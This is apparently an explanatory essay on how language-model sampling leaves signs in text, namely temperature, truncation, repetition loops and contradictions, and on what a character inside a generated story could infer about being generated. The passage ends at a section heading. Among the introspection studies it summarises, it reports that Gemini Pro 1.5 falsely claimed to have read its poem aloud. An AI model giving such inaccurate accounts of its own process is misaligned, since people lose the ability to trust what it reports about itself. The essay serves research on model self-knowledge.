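# Signs of machine sampling in a text, and what a character generated in that text could infer from them

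## How a story is sampled from a model, and what a character in it can observe

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the opening of a story, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a program can produce a whole story by picking one word at a time from those predictions. Stories produced this way sometimes show signs of it, such as the same paragraph appearing three times in a row or a lady in Victorian London taking out a mobile phone. Readers use these signs to guess whether a machine or a person wrote the text.

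A character in the story could in principle use these clues too. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus. In some of the resulting stories, the characters began to wonder whether their world was a dream or a simulation, most often right after a mistake like the mobile phone. This may be only because the model was predicting what sort of story would contain such a mistake, and a story about a simulation is a fair guess. Even so, anyone able to notice the phone can ask what it is evidence of. Here, a *sign* is a feature of a text that is more probable when a language model sampled the text than when a person wrote it. A sign's value to a character depends on how sampling works and on what the character can observe.

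### Drawing one token at a time

A model's unit of prediction is the *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *context* is all the text that it conditions on when it produces the next token: any instructions, plus everything in the story so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the loop. The model turns the context into a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the cycle starts again. This is *sampling*. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for choosing tokens, write as

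$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid W_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},W_0)$$

where $W_0$ stands for the words the story starts from. Plain sampling has no step for going back. If an unlucky draw puts a phone in the lady's hand, the phone stays, and every later token has to continue a story with a phone in it.

Suppose a story set in 1880 has reached the words "She opened her bag and took out her", and suppose, to keep the sums short, that only four tokens can follow. (A real vocabulary holds many thousands.) The model gives each token a score $s$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the rule that *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) also uses, in which a number $T$ divides the score inside the exponential:

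$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. Below 1 it sharpens the probabilities and above 1 it flattens them.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| purse | 4 | 86.7% | 65.7% | 47.4% | 66.5% |
| gloves | 3 | 11.7% | 24.2% | 28.7% | 24.5% |
| watch | 2 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| phone | 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% |

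The scores are the same in every column, but the phone is about 220 times more likely at temperature 2 than at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "purse" approaches 1. Always taking the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and Wang and colleagues describe its output as repetitive and overly predictable.

The last column shows *truncation*, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) defines the common versions. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. In the example, purse, gloves and watch together hold 98.8% at temperature 1, so top-p with a threshold of 95% drops the phone. At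 temperature 2 they hold only 93.6%, so top-p keeps the phone. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) criticises top-p and min-p because they let more unsuitable tokens through when the distribution is flatter. Top-k with k = 3 would drop the phone at every temperature, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. The result also depends on which step comes first, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, truncates before applying temperature by default.

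Improbable tokens are common in a story of any length. If unlikely tokens together have 1% of the probability at each step and the sampler doesn't truncate them, a 1,000-token story will contain about ten. Most will be harmless, such as an odd adjective or a surprising name, but occasionally one will be an anachronism, such as a phone in a story set before phones existed.

How much a high temperature damages the output varies by model. La Rosa puts the usual default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, and tested thirteen freely downloadable models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On the multiple-choice set, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between the lowest and the highest setting, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer, not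 because they gave wrong answers. Text that dissolves into gibberish is therefore a sign of sampling at a high temperature from certain models. These were small models answering exam questions, and the figures won't transfer to novels from a large one. But a story sampled at ordinary settings will usually hang together, so a character in it may go a long time without seeing the text break down. Users of some newer models can no longer choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a reseller of access to models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or truncation setting that a user supplies, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of that later model.

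### The model and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the continuation of books, news articles, forum threads and computer code, which produces a *base model*. During post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant's replies suit them, which produces a *post-trained model*. Both use the same sampling loop, but their text can differ a good deal at the same setting. La Rosa compared Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B, which share a base and differ only in post-training. At high temperature, Llama's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 38 points and Hermes's fell by 19.

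A *character* is a person or speaker in the generated text, distinct from the model that generates it. Marks and colleagues give a short example that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue this story sensibly, the model must keep track of what each of them wants and believes. The narration states that David wants the job, so that fact is in the context and affects every later token. But Linda doesn't know it, and readers would call it a plot hole if she suddenly did without being told.

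Shanahan and colleagues make the same distinction with the terms "simulator" and "simulacra". They compare the model to an improvising performer with no script or fixed part, and use the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object hasn't necessarily picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. For a character, the contents of a locked drawer would likewise be undecided until a sentence mentions them.

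That 2023 picture now needs qualifying. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) drew fifty completions from each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food. In every domain, the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B settled on one favourite topic far more often than the base model did. Its topic appears to be largely fixed before the first token of the answer. So, at least in a text from a post-trained model, some contents of the drawer may already be likely well before anyone opens it.

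Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant people talk to in a chat product is also a character, closer to Linda than to the network. They are unsure how complete this account is, and G. and Lindsey argue that post-training ties a model more closely to the Assistant than to other characters. Counting the Assistant as a character is useful for questions of evidence, because the Assistant appears in a chat log, where a character can observe a great deal.

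### What the character can perceive

Evidence about a story's origin can be in the events of the story world, in the wording on the page, or in quantities inside the model. The phone's appearance is an event in the story world, so anyone in the room can see it, and a Victorian who has never seen such an object has good reason to be puzzled.

A story's wording belongs to the text, and its characters usually can't observe it. Schmidt's *Pleading the Case*, an essay on philosophical literary criticism, distinguishes a work of fiction from the fictional world it realises, using Shakespeare's *Othello* as an example. Most of the play is in verse, as the Utah Shakespeare Festival's *Shakespeare's Language* explains, but its Venetians don't live in a city where people talk in metre. Authors can still let a character notice the wording. In *As You Like It*, Jaques leaves because Orlando has started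 speaking blank verse.

What a character can observe of generated text usually depends on the text's form. Suppose a paragraph about fog over a harbour appears twice, word for word, in third-person narration. The text describes one fog twice, and the harbourmaster can't notice the repetition because the narration isn't an object in the story world. If the same paragraph appears twice in the harbourmaster's diary, the harbourmaster can turn back a page and see the repetition, because the diary is an object in that world. Similarly, a participant in a chat log can scroll up, and a character who says the same sentence five times can hear the repetition.

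Some forms fall between these. In a memoir, the old man at his desk could notice that he has written a page twice, but the boy he is writing about could not. Narration can also repeat an action as well as a description. If the harbourmaster comes in and hangs up his coat, and two lines later comes in and hangs up his coat, it isn't clear whether he arrived twice or the text described one arrival twice. Only a character who remembers two arrivals has any evidence of the repetition.

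The model's context contains none of these distinctions. Narration, diary entries and dialogue are all tokens, and the next token depends on all of them. After three identical paragraphs of narration, a generated harbourmaster may therefore remark that the fog is the same again, word for word. The remark is true of the text, but he had no way of knowing that, just as Linda had no way of knowing about David. The model produced his line by conditioning on the narration, which nothing in the story lets him read.

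The deepest level consists of quantities that appear neither in the world nor on the page. The *surprise* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms and temperature 1, "purse" in the example has a surprise of 0.42 and "phone" has 4.42. The *entropy* of a prediction is the average surprise of the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It measures how uncertain the prediction is, and here it is 0.89. People with access to a model can compute both quantities for any text, and both tend to be low for text that a post-trained model produced itself.

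A character can't look these numbers up unless someone writes them into the story, but the numbers can still influence what the character says. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B, and pushing the network's activity towards the high-surprise end made its next predictions more uncertain. An unexpected token thus changes the state from which the model produces the character's next line. It is doubtful that this counts as perception by the character, since it is more like a change in background conditions than something the character has seen.

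### What never enters the context

The sampling settings are outside the text. The program applies the temperature after the model has produced its scores, and doesn't give the model the number. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding for love hidden in scents and correctly answered "high". The model's only evidence of the setting was the sentence it had written, which was by then part of its context.

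This way of inferring the temperature has limits. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied the instruction. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and models asked for a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than guessing, and a model judged the temperature of its own sentences no better than other models did. A single sentence provides little evidence, though, and several pages of increasingly incoherent prose would provide more. A character is worse off than these models in one respect, because nobody has told it that there is a temperature to estimate.

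Rejected drafts leave no trace either. Shanahan and colleagues picture generation as a tree in which every possible token opens a branch and sampling follows one path. A person can go back and try another, and Janus built a tool called Loom that makes this easier by showing several continuations at each point and letting the user choose. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* includes a passage from a Harry Potter story in which Professor Quirrell lectures on a magical book with many possible narrative branches, whose spirits are self-aware only on its pages. The blogger calls the demonstration rigged, because Janus picked a favourite after a long time exploring continuations and the blogger then quoted the best parts. Selection like this can make rare remarks likely to appear. If one continuation in 100 contains a remark about being generated, someone who draws 100 has about a 63% chance of finding at least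 one. The remark reads the same whether it came on the first try or the hundredth, so neither the reader nor Quirrell can tell from the words alone how many drafts were rejected.

The last item on the list is edits, where the rule has an exception. A person may delete a sentence and type another in its place, and the tokens aren't labeled with who wrote them. G. and Lindsey inserted the opening words of an answer, on a topic of their choosing, and asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone had written the beginning for it. In five of the eight domains, short insertions reliably triggered detection, and the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers could flip the verdict by altering the model's stored representation of the question, which suggests that the model was comparing the inserted topic with the one it had been about to choose. So the context never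 records that an edit was made, but a clumsy edit may leave a mismatch that a post-trained model can detect. The test used short answers to simple questions, and a subtle edit in the middle of a novel is much harder to detect.

### Three hypotheses and the likelihood ratio

A character who finds a mobile phone in 1880 has three hypotheses to weigh about the text they are in: it records real events, a person invented it, or a language model sampled it. Mixed cases exist, such as a novelist editing machine drafts, but the three pure ones are enough to show how evidence works.

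The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{hypothesis A})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{hypothesis B})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a mobile phone appears in 20 of every 1,000 sampled stories set in 1880, and in 5 of every 1,000 written by people, whether as a joke, through time travel or by carelessness. A phone is then 4 times as likely to appear in a sampled story as in a human-written one. Suppose also that a phone appears in 1 of every 100,000 true records of 1880, because somebody misdated a transcript. It is then 2,000 times as likely to appear in a sampled story as in a true record.

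The gap between 4 and 2,000 matters a great deal for characters, because most strange events are strong evidence that the text doesn't record reality but much weaker evidence that a machine wrote it rather than a novelist. A character who reasons "this can't be real, so a language model is writing me" has overlooked the possibility of a human novelist, and novelists have long written about impossible events.

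The absence of a phone is also evidence, though weak. On the same figures, 980 in 1,000 sampled stories contain no phone, compared with 995 in 1,000 human ones, so a story without a phone has a ratio of 0.985, which barely changes the probability that it was sampled. An editor's selection can also make a ratio useless, and the character cannot observe the editor's habits. If an editor rejects every story with a phone, the 20 falls to zero, and phones are no longer a sign of sampling in anything that editor publishes.

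In the temperature test of Song and colleagues, a wild sentence might have been evidence of a high temperature. But once someone has asked for a wild sentence, it is about as likely at a low temperature as at a high one, so the ratio falls to around 1 and the sentence carries almost no information about the setting. Similarly, an impossible object in a story is weak evidence if the story is a fantasy, where the reader expects impossible objects. The ratio gives only the factor by which an observation changes the odds between the hypotheses, so the conclusion also depends on the odds before the observation, which statisticians call the prior odds.

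### Whether the evidence is good, and where the remark came from

When a character says that a language model is generating the story, we can ask whether the signs in the text support that conclusion and, separately, whether the character's remark came from reasoning about those signs. The likelihood ratio bears on the first question, and we can calculate it even for a story in which no character makes such a remark.

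Comșa and Shanahan offer a test for the second. They count a model's report about itself as introspective only if the report is accurate and a causal process connects it to the state it describes. They think the elephant sentences met this standard, but Song and colleagues think the standard is far too easy to meet, and compare meeting it to reading one's own fever off a thermometer. Gemini Pro 1.5's account of how it wrote a short poem failed the test. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had not done, and was most likely imitating the many writers in its training data who describe how they write.

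Characters who discover that their world is artificial are also common in fiction, so a model can produce one without any sign in the text to prompt the discovery. To test whether a sign mattered, one would have to remove it, sample the continuation again many times, and see whether the character remarked on being generated less often. *ANIMASK* (2026) uses a similar method to study personality. It replays frozen stories and removes a character's assigned personality at each decision to see what the model would have done without it. Where the model's choice differs from the character's, the model's is more cautious, even when the model is given the character's description. A character's behaviour therefore comes partly from the model's own tendencies, and a remark about being generated could as well.

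Even a character with good evidence and a sound argument must still recognize that they apply to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) borrows an example from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads about Brad Pitt in the newspaper. He learns a lot about the actor, but does nothing about the actor's medication until it occurs to him that he might be the actor. Similarly, a character may know all about language models and have a badly repetitive diary open on the desk without connecting the two.

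GPT-3 sometimes produced the connection more directly. In one of Janus's samples, it got stuck repeating the word "and", then wrote a sentence introducing an essay on how to use GPT-2, its predecessor. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that much of the endlessly repeating text in the training data came from discussions of GPT-2, so a loop made such a discussion the likely continuation. GPT-3 could have written the sentence without weighing any hypotheses, yet it was nearly right about the source of the text. Someone who did weigh the hypotheses might have cited the same loop as evidence. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often models get stuck like this and how often people do.

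## Repetition and loops

A *loop* is a passage that a model repeats word for word, often until the program running it reaches a length limit. In an example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model describing a cemetery writes "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." It then keeps repeating that sentence instead of continuing the description.

### How a loop forms and why it lasts

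Most language models use a mechanism called *attention*, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. Some of these, called *induction heads*, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. This copying is usually useful. For example, it helps a model spell an unusual surname the same way on every page.

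Suppose the model has finished the cemetery sentence and begins the next one with "The cemetery", which is a normal way to continue. In the first sentence "is" followed "cemetery", so copying makes "is" more probable. After "cemetery is", copying favours "designed", and so on to the full stop. The context now contains two identical sentences, and if a third begins the same way, both make the same continuation more probable.

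*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this build-up. The probability of a repeated word, such as "located", rose with almost every added copy. The researchers pasted the copies into the context themselves, because real loops often contain stray tokens and small changes that spoil the measurement. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, used the same method on eleven newer open models. They took about 300 sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia, plus some handwritten passages, and repeated each one up to 200 times.

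| Copies already in the context | What Chen and Wang measured |
|---|---|
| 1 | The typical token of the next copy has a probability above 95% in all eleven models |
| 5 to 71, depending on the model | In half of the sentences, every single token has reached at least 90% |
| 200 | The typical token is at 99.75% in the model with the weakest effect (Llama-3.2-3B) and 99.999998% in the one with the strongest (Gemma-2-9B) |
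| 200 | The chance of leaving the loop at some point in the next copy is between 1 in 10 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 1 in 6,300 (Qwen3-8B) |

Leaving is easier than the figures for a typical token suggest, because a single different token is enough and a sentence offers many chances to produce one. If $Q_j$ is the probability of getting through one more copy when $j$ copies are already there, the probability that a loop with $k$ copies lasts for at least $m$ more is

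$$P(T_k\ge m)=Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

If $Q$ stays at 0.9, the loop has a 35% chance of lasting ten more copies and almost no chance of lasting a hundred. With Qwen3-8B's figure, it has a 98% chance of lasting a hundred.

Those numbers are for plain sampling. Truncation can make it impossible to leave the loop, since top-p with a threshold of 90% leaves only one candidate once the loop's token has reached 90% probability. With that setting, between 71% and 100% of the passages that Chen and Wang tested ended up with no exit at any token. Removing truncation helps only a little, because the chance of escape is still tiny, even over an output of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 and with no truncation, Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 lists, tables and similar outputs, compared with 59 at its recommended settings.

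Attention narrows as the loop goes on. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attention heads lock onto the last stretch of text, and that this happens later in larger models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that attends mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens are all copies, the rest of the story is still in the context but has little effect on what comes next.

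Whether a text falls into a loop can depend on a word or two. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 passages from a Llama model, found the point where each loop began, and replaced the first two tokens there with other likely ones. The share of repetitive passages fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. If the second sentence about the cemetery had begun with "Visitors", the text might not have looped.

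### Competing explanations

Copying is a better explanation of why loops continue than of why they start. The oldest proposed cause is the method of choosing tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documented repetition in text from methods that look for the most probable continuation, and introduced top-p sampling. The gap between greedy decoding and sampling in Lee and colleagues' results supports this explanation. But models with the same decoding settings differ a great deal in how often they loop, so the settings can't be the whole cause.

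Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, turned to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Their method adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that the text has already used, and *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives it as

$$-\sum_{c}\log(1-p(c))$$

where $c$ runs over the earlier tokens, leaving out the correct next one. An old token with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs only 0.1. This reduces repetition, although Lee and colleagues note that such methods often make the model's predictions worse in general. It is also possible for a penalty to suppress a fault that the original objective didn't cause.

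Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute repetitive output to repetition in the training data. They found a strong correlation between the two, and loops became much rarer when they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. They argue that the other remedies work because each of them in effect penalises the repetitions in the training data.

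None of this explains very well why loops came back in *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace the problem to things the model failed to learn. Suppose the training text takes a useful next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. Starting over is easy to learn, but the useful step is hard, and a model that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones will split that 70% evenly, giving each of the five 14%. Starting over, at 30%, is then the most probable single action, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A small network that Pipis and colleagues trained on a path-finding puzzle behaved much like this. By analogy, a model that can't work out how to advance a plot may repeat an earlier action instead, such as the harbourmaster hanging up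 his coat.

In the same puzzle, when one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the network's probability of starting over climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly level. So very little looping text in the training data is enough for a model to learn that loops continue.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 ready-made models to see whether the data or the trained network matters more to repetition. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes the most probable next one, moves the two-token window along by one and continues. It measures the share of 96 random starts that end on a token that keeps producing itself. Among four models of similar size trained on the same text, that share was 43% for Pythia-160M, 5% for GPT-Neo-125M and 0% for the other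 two, so training data and size together don't settle whether a model gets stuck in this test. In a wider comparison of Pythia and GPT-Neo models, six out of seven tended towards the same token, the line break, but only the Pythia models stayed on it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determines which token a model reaches, while something in the network determines whether it stays there.

The study can't establish much beyond this, as Vera Zúñiga says at length. It compares finished models, so it can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training and observed the result. It also doesn't identify what in the network makes the difference. The two-token window is another serious restriction, because it leaves almost no room for copies to accumulate, and in four of six models the effect disappeared when the window grew to 16 tokens. The rival explanations may be largely compatible, since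 gaps in learning and low temperature explain well how a loop starts, and copying, learned from repetitive data, explains well why it lasts.

### How often current models loop

The figures below come from works that define looping differently. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word-parts appears at least 20 times, while Chen and Wang require five copies in a row that cover at least 60 tokens.

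| Models | Task | Outputs with a loop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 32B | Competition mathematics, low temperature | 76% and 37% | Pipis and colleagues |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B, whose output it learned from | The same | 30% and 4% | Pipis and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Puzzles and long sums chosen to cause loops | 62% | Duan and colleagues |
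| Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | 6.7% and 7.4% | Duan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary exam questions | 0% and 0% | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Lists, tables, logs and similar formats | 20.8% and 16.1% | Chen and Wang |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Prose | 0% and 7.2% | Chen and Wang |

Small reasoning models at low temperature loop the most, and a loop can take up most of the output. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on difficult science questions with greedy decoding, and more than 55% of all tokens were in paragraphs that nearly duplicated an earlier one. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher models.

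When the commercial models in the table repeated themselves, they mostly repeated digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on a sentence only with their reasoning mode on, and then in only 0.3% of the tasks. Both date from 2025, and their successors may loop even less. So a character in a story from a large commercial model will probably never encounter a loop, but one in a long text from a small open model might well encounter one, especially if the text is a ship's log or a list of accounts.

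### People repeat themselves too

People also repeat text, on purpose or by mistake. A ballad returns to its refrain, and in a litany the congregation gives the same response to every petition. A scribe whose eye slips back up the page can copy a line twice, and someone using a word processor can paste a paragraph twice. Time-loop stories repeat events deliberately, as in the film *Groundhog Day*, where the same song wakes the hero every morning. A harbour log may accurately read "Fog. No arrivals." for nine days running.

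Most of these repetitions look different from a loop. Refrains and responses come back after something new, a scribe's slip usually adds one extra copy, and the scenes of a time-loop story change as the hero tries something else. The cemetery sentence repeats with nothing in between, in the middle of ordinary prose, for no reason and with no sign of stopping. Human writing rarely looks like that, but in the film *The Shining*, a wife discovers that her husband's manuscript is one sentence typed over and over, which would be hard to tell from a loop by the wording alone.

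Models also repeat text on request. Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat text, for example by copying a sentence eight times or putting the same chorus after every verse, and both succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. A repeated chorus is therefore almost no evidence either way. With DRY, a widely used setting that penalises repetition, success fell to about 10%, and Llama-3.1-8B never completed a chorus task. A ballad whose chorus is missing or keeps changing for no reason might therefore be slightly better evidence, since a model sampled with such a penalty could have written it.

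The likelihood ratio for a true loop in prose can be large. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7.2% of its prose pieces. If one human piece in 10,000 contained a similar run, which is only a guess, the ratio would be 720 in favour of that model over a human author. Qwen3-4B produced no loops in 180 prose pieces, so its true rate could be as high as 1.7% or practically zero, and its ratio is unknown. Loops are also the easiest fault for an editor to notice and cut, which makes them rarer in sampled stories that have reached readers. The absence of a loop is very weak evidence against sampling, because even Llama-3.1-8B produced no loop in more than 90% of its prose pieces.

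A character may also have ordinary explanations for repetition. A harbourmaster who finds forty identical entries in his diary, all in his own handwriting, may suspect illness or a practical joke before he suspects a language model. Both are possible in a real harbour, so the diary is weaker evidence that his world isn't real than an object from the wrong century would be.

### Remarking on a loop means leaving it

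A character can comment on a loop only by leaving it, because commenting means writing something other than the loop's next word. Until then, the harbourmaster can only write the same entry again, however good his evidence has become. The chance that he comments during any one copy therefore can't be higher than the chance of leaving the loop during that copy. For the models in the first table, the chance of leaving was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 6,300 after 200 copies, and it is zero once truncation has removed every option except the loop's next word. Most exits won't be comments, since a new heading or a change of subject also ends a loop.

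As a passage repeats, the character gains evidence that a machine is sampling the text but becomes less able to act on it. After two copies he can still say almost anything, but the repetition may be an ordinary writing mistake. The evidence is overwhelming by the two hundredth copy, but by then he will most likely write another.

One exception is a loop that repeats the line "I have written this before." The harbourmaster has no grounds for writing it the first time. Every later copy is true, though the model produces it only because it is copying the earlier text.

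A character's best chance to make a real comment on a loop may come before the exact copying begins. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models first keep returning to the same few points in different words. Words such as "wait" and "but" become more frequent at this stage, and the next token is often quite uncertain. A monitor they trained on the models' internal states flagged loops between 37 and 51 sentences before the exact repetition, depending on the model. It caught 64% to 76% of the loops but also flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs. A character at this stage could easily say "we keep coming back to this". People who are stuck on a problem also return to the same points, so the observation does little to distinguish a model from a human author.

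Something outside the model can also stop a loop. Chen and Wang designed a penalty that grows each time the same continuation recurs, and loops then ended after a median of five or six copies. By that point the text contains several identical passages, and the character can say something new, but the penalty doesn't make him comment on the repetition. In a chat log, the length limit may cut off the reply, and the user may then complain about the repetition. The Assistant can look back at its reply and agree, but only after the user has pointed the repetition out.

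### The run of "and" before GPT-2

A loop can end with a sentence about language models, as in one GPT-3 sample. According to Astral Codex Ten, the sample came from one of Janus's attempts to have GPT-3 write the documentation for Loom, the branching story tool. The text introduced a sample continuation, followed by six lines containing only "and" and then the sentence "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model." Other loops reportedly ended with a statement that the text was an example of what a transformer language model produces.

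The blog's explanation is that many of the loops in GPT-3's training data came from discussions of GPT-2. This is plausible and also accounts for the wrong name. But the documentation was already about an AI writing tool, so a sentence about a language model would have been fairly likely there even without a loop. One sample isn't enough to distinguish the two causes. Doing so would require sampling many continuations without the six lines.

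### Whether the network registers the loop

Duan and colleagues found that entropy drops towards zero when a loop begins. They also found that the network's internal state at the same word in successive copies becomes almost identical after many copies. If the state at the fortieth copy is nearly the same as at the thirty-ninth, it may hold little information about how many copies came before.

Xie and colleagues trained a very simple classifier to recognise looping from the network's internal state at each paragraph break. They trained it on 1,000 chains of reasoning in which they had marked where the looping began. On unseen science questions at a temperature of 0.6, it was right about 94% of the time for one 7-billion-parameter model, but on competition problems it was right only 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are "self-aware" when they are trapped in a loop.

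The classifier shows that the network contains information about the loop, which a researcher with labelled examples can find. It doesn't show that the model can report the loop, and the models mostly kept repeating. The presence of this information is unsurprising, since a network that predicts the next copy with near certainty must in some way register that it is copying. A better test would be to interrupt a loop and ask the model what it had been doing, with the repeated text hidden so that it couldn't find the answer by rereading.

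Tools that break loops can make the repetition harder for a character to notice. Xie and colleagues' program deletes the repeated passages and prompts the model to continue, so the harbourmaster's diary would no longer contain them. LoopGuard leaves the text alone but removes most of the repetitions from the stored data that attention works on. The diary would still contain the forty identical entries, but the model would have little access to them when writing the harbourmaster's next line.

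## Sudden jumps and contradictions

A jump can occur when the sampler happens to draw an improbable token, whereas a loop forms when a few tokens become too probable. Suppose the harbourmaster is sitting at his desk, the next sentence begins "From the", and the sampler draws "saddle" instead of "window". He now appears to be on a horse, and this must be either explained or ignored in the rest of the story.

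### A slip stays in the text

Even a low rate of slips adds up over a story. Take an invented rate of one serious slip per 1,000 tokens, and assume that every token carries the same independent risk. The probability that a passage of $n$ tokens contains at least one slip is then

$$P(\text{at least one slip})=1-0.999^{n}$$

This gives a 26% chance of at least one slip in 300 tokens, 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000. At one slip per 100,000 tokens, a 5,000-token story would have only a 5% chance of containing one.

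Real slips are not independent, because the model conditions its later text on each one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT questions such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any working. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. After the wrong answer, a false factorisation was the natural way to continue. The tests used greedy decoding, so the wrong answer was the model's most probable one, not an unlucky draw.

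Kushal Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely a false claim is to follow another false claim in factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71, although that model made fewer false claims overall. If slips in fiction cluster like this, the formula overstates how many passages contain a slip and understates how many slips those passages contain. But this is a single-author preprint about factual text, and stories may behave differently.

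In a story, the pressure to stay consistent can also repair a slip. The sentence might continue "From the saddle he used as a desk chair, he watched the fog come in", and a reader would take the saddle for a charming detail. A slip repaired this well leaves almost no sign, and human novelists rescue odd sentences in the same way.

### Losing track of earlier facts

The other main source of contradictions is error in the model's predictions, which can cause them even without an unlucky draw. If chapter one gives the harbourmaster's wife green eyes, that fact is still in the context in chapter six, but it may have too little influence on the prediction. "Brown" could then be the most probable next token, and truncation wouldn't remove it, because truncation removes only tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

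Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured where such contradictions occur. They gave about twenty systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to search the stories for contradictions. A contradiction about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the fact it contradicted. For dates and times the gap was 30%, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For slips of perspective, such as a narrator changing from "I" to "he", it was only 5%.

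A character could in principle notice that a town has moved or that a friend's name has changed, since both are facts of the story world. The character usually can't observe a change from "I" to "he", because only the wording has changed. Even a changed fact may go unnoticed, because the same model writes both the wife's eyes and the harbourmaster's thoughts about them. If "green" no longer influences the description, it probably no longer influences his reaction either, and he won't find her brown eyes unusual.

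### How often generated stories contradict themselves

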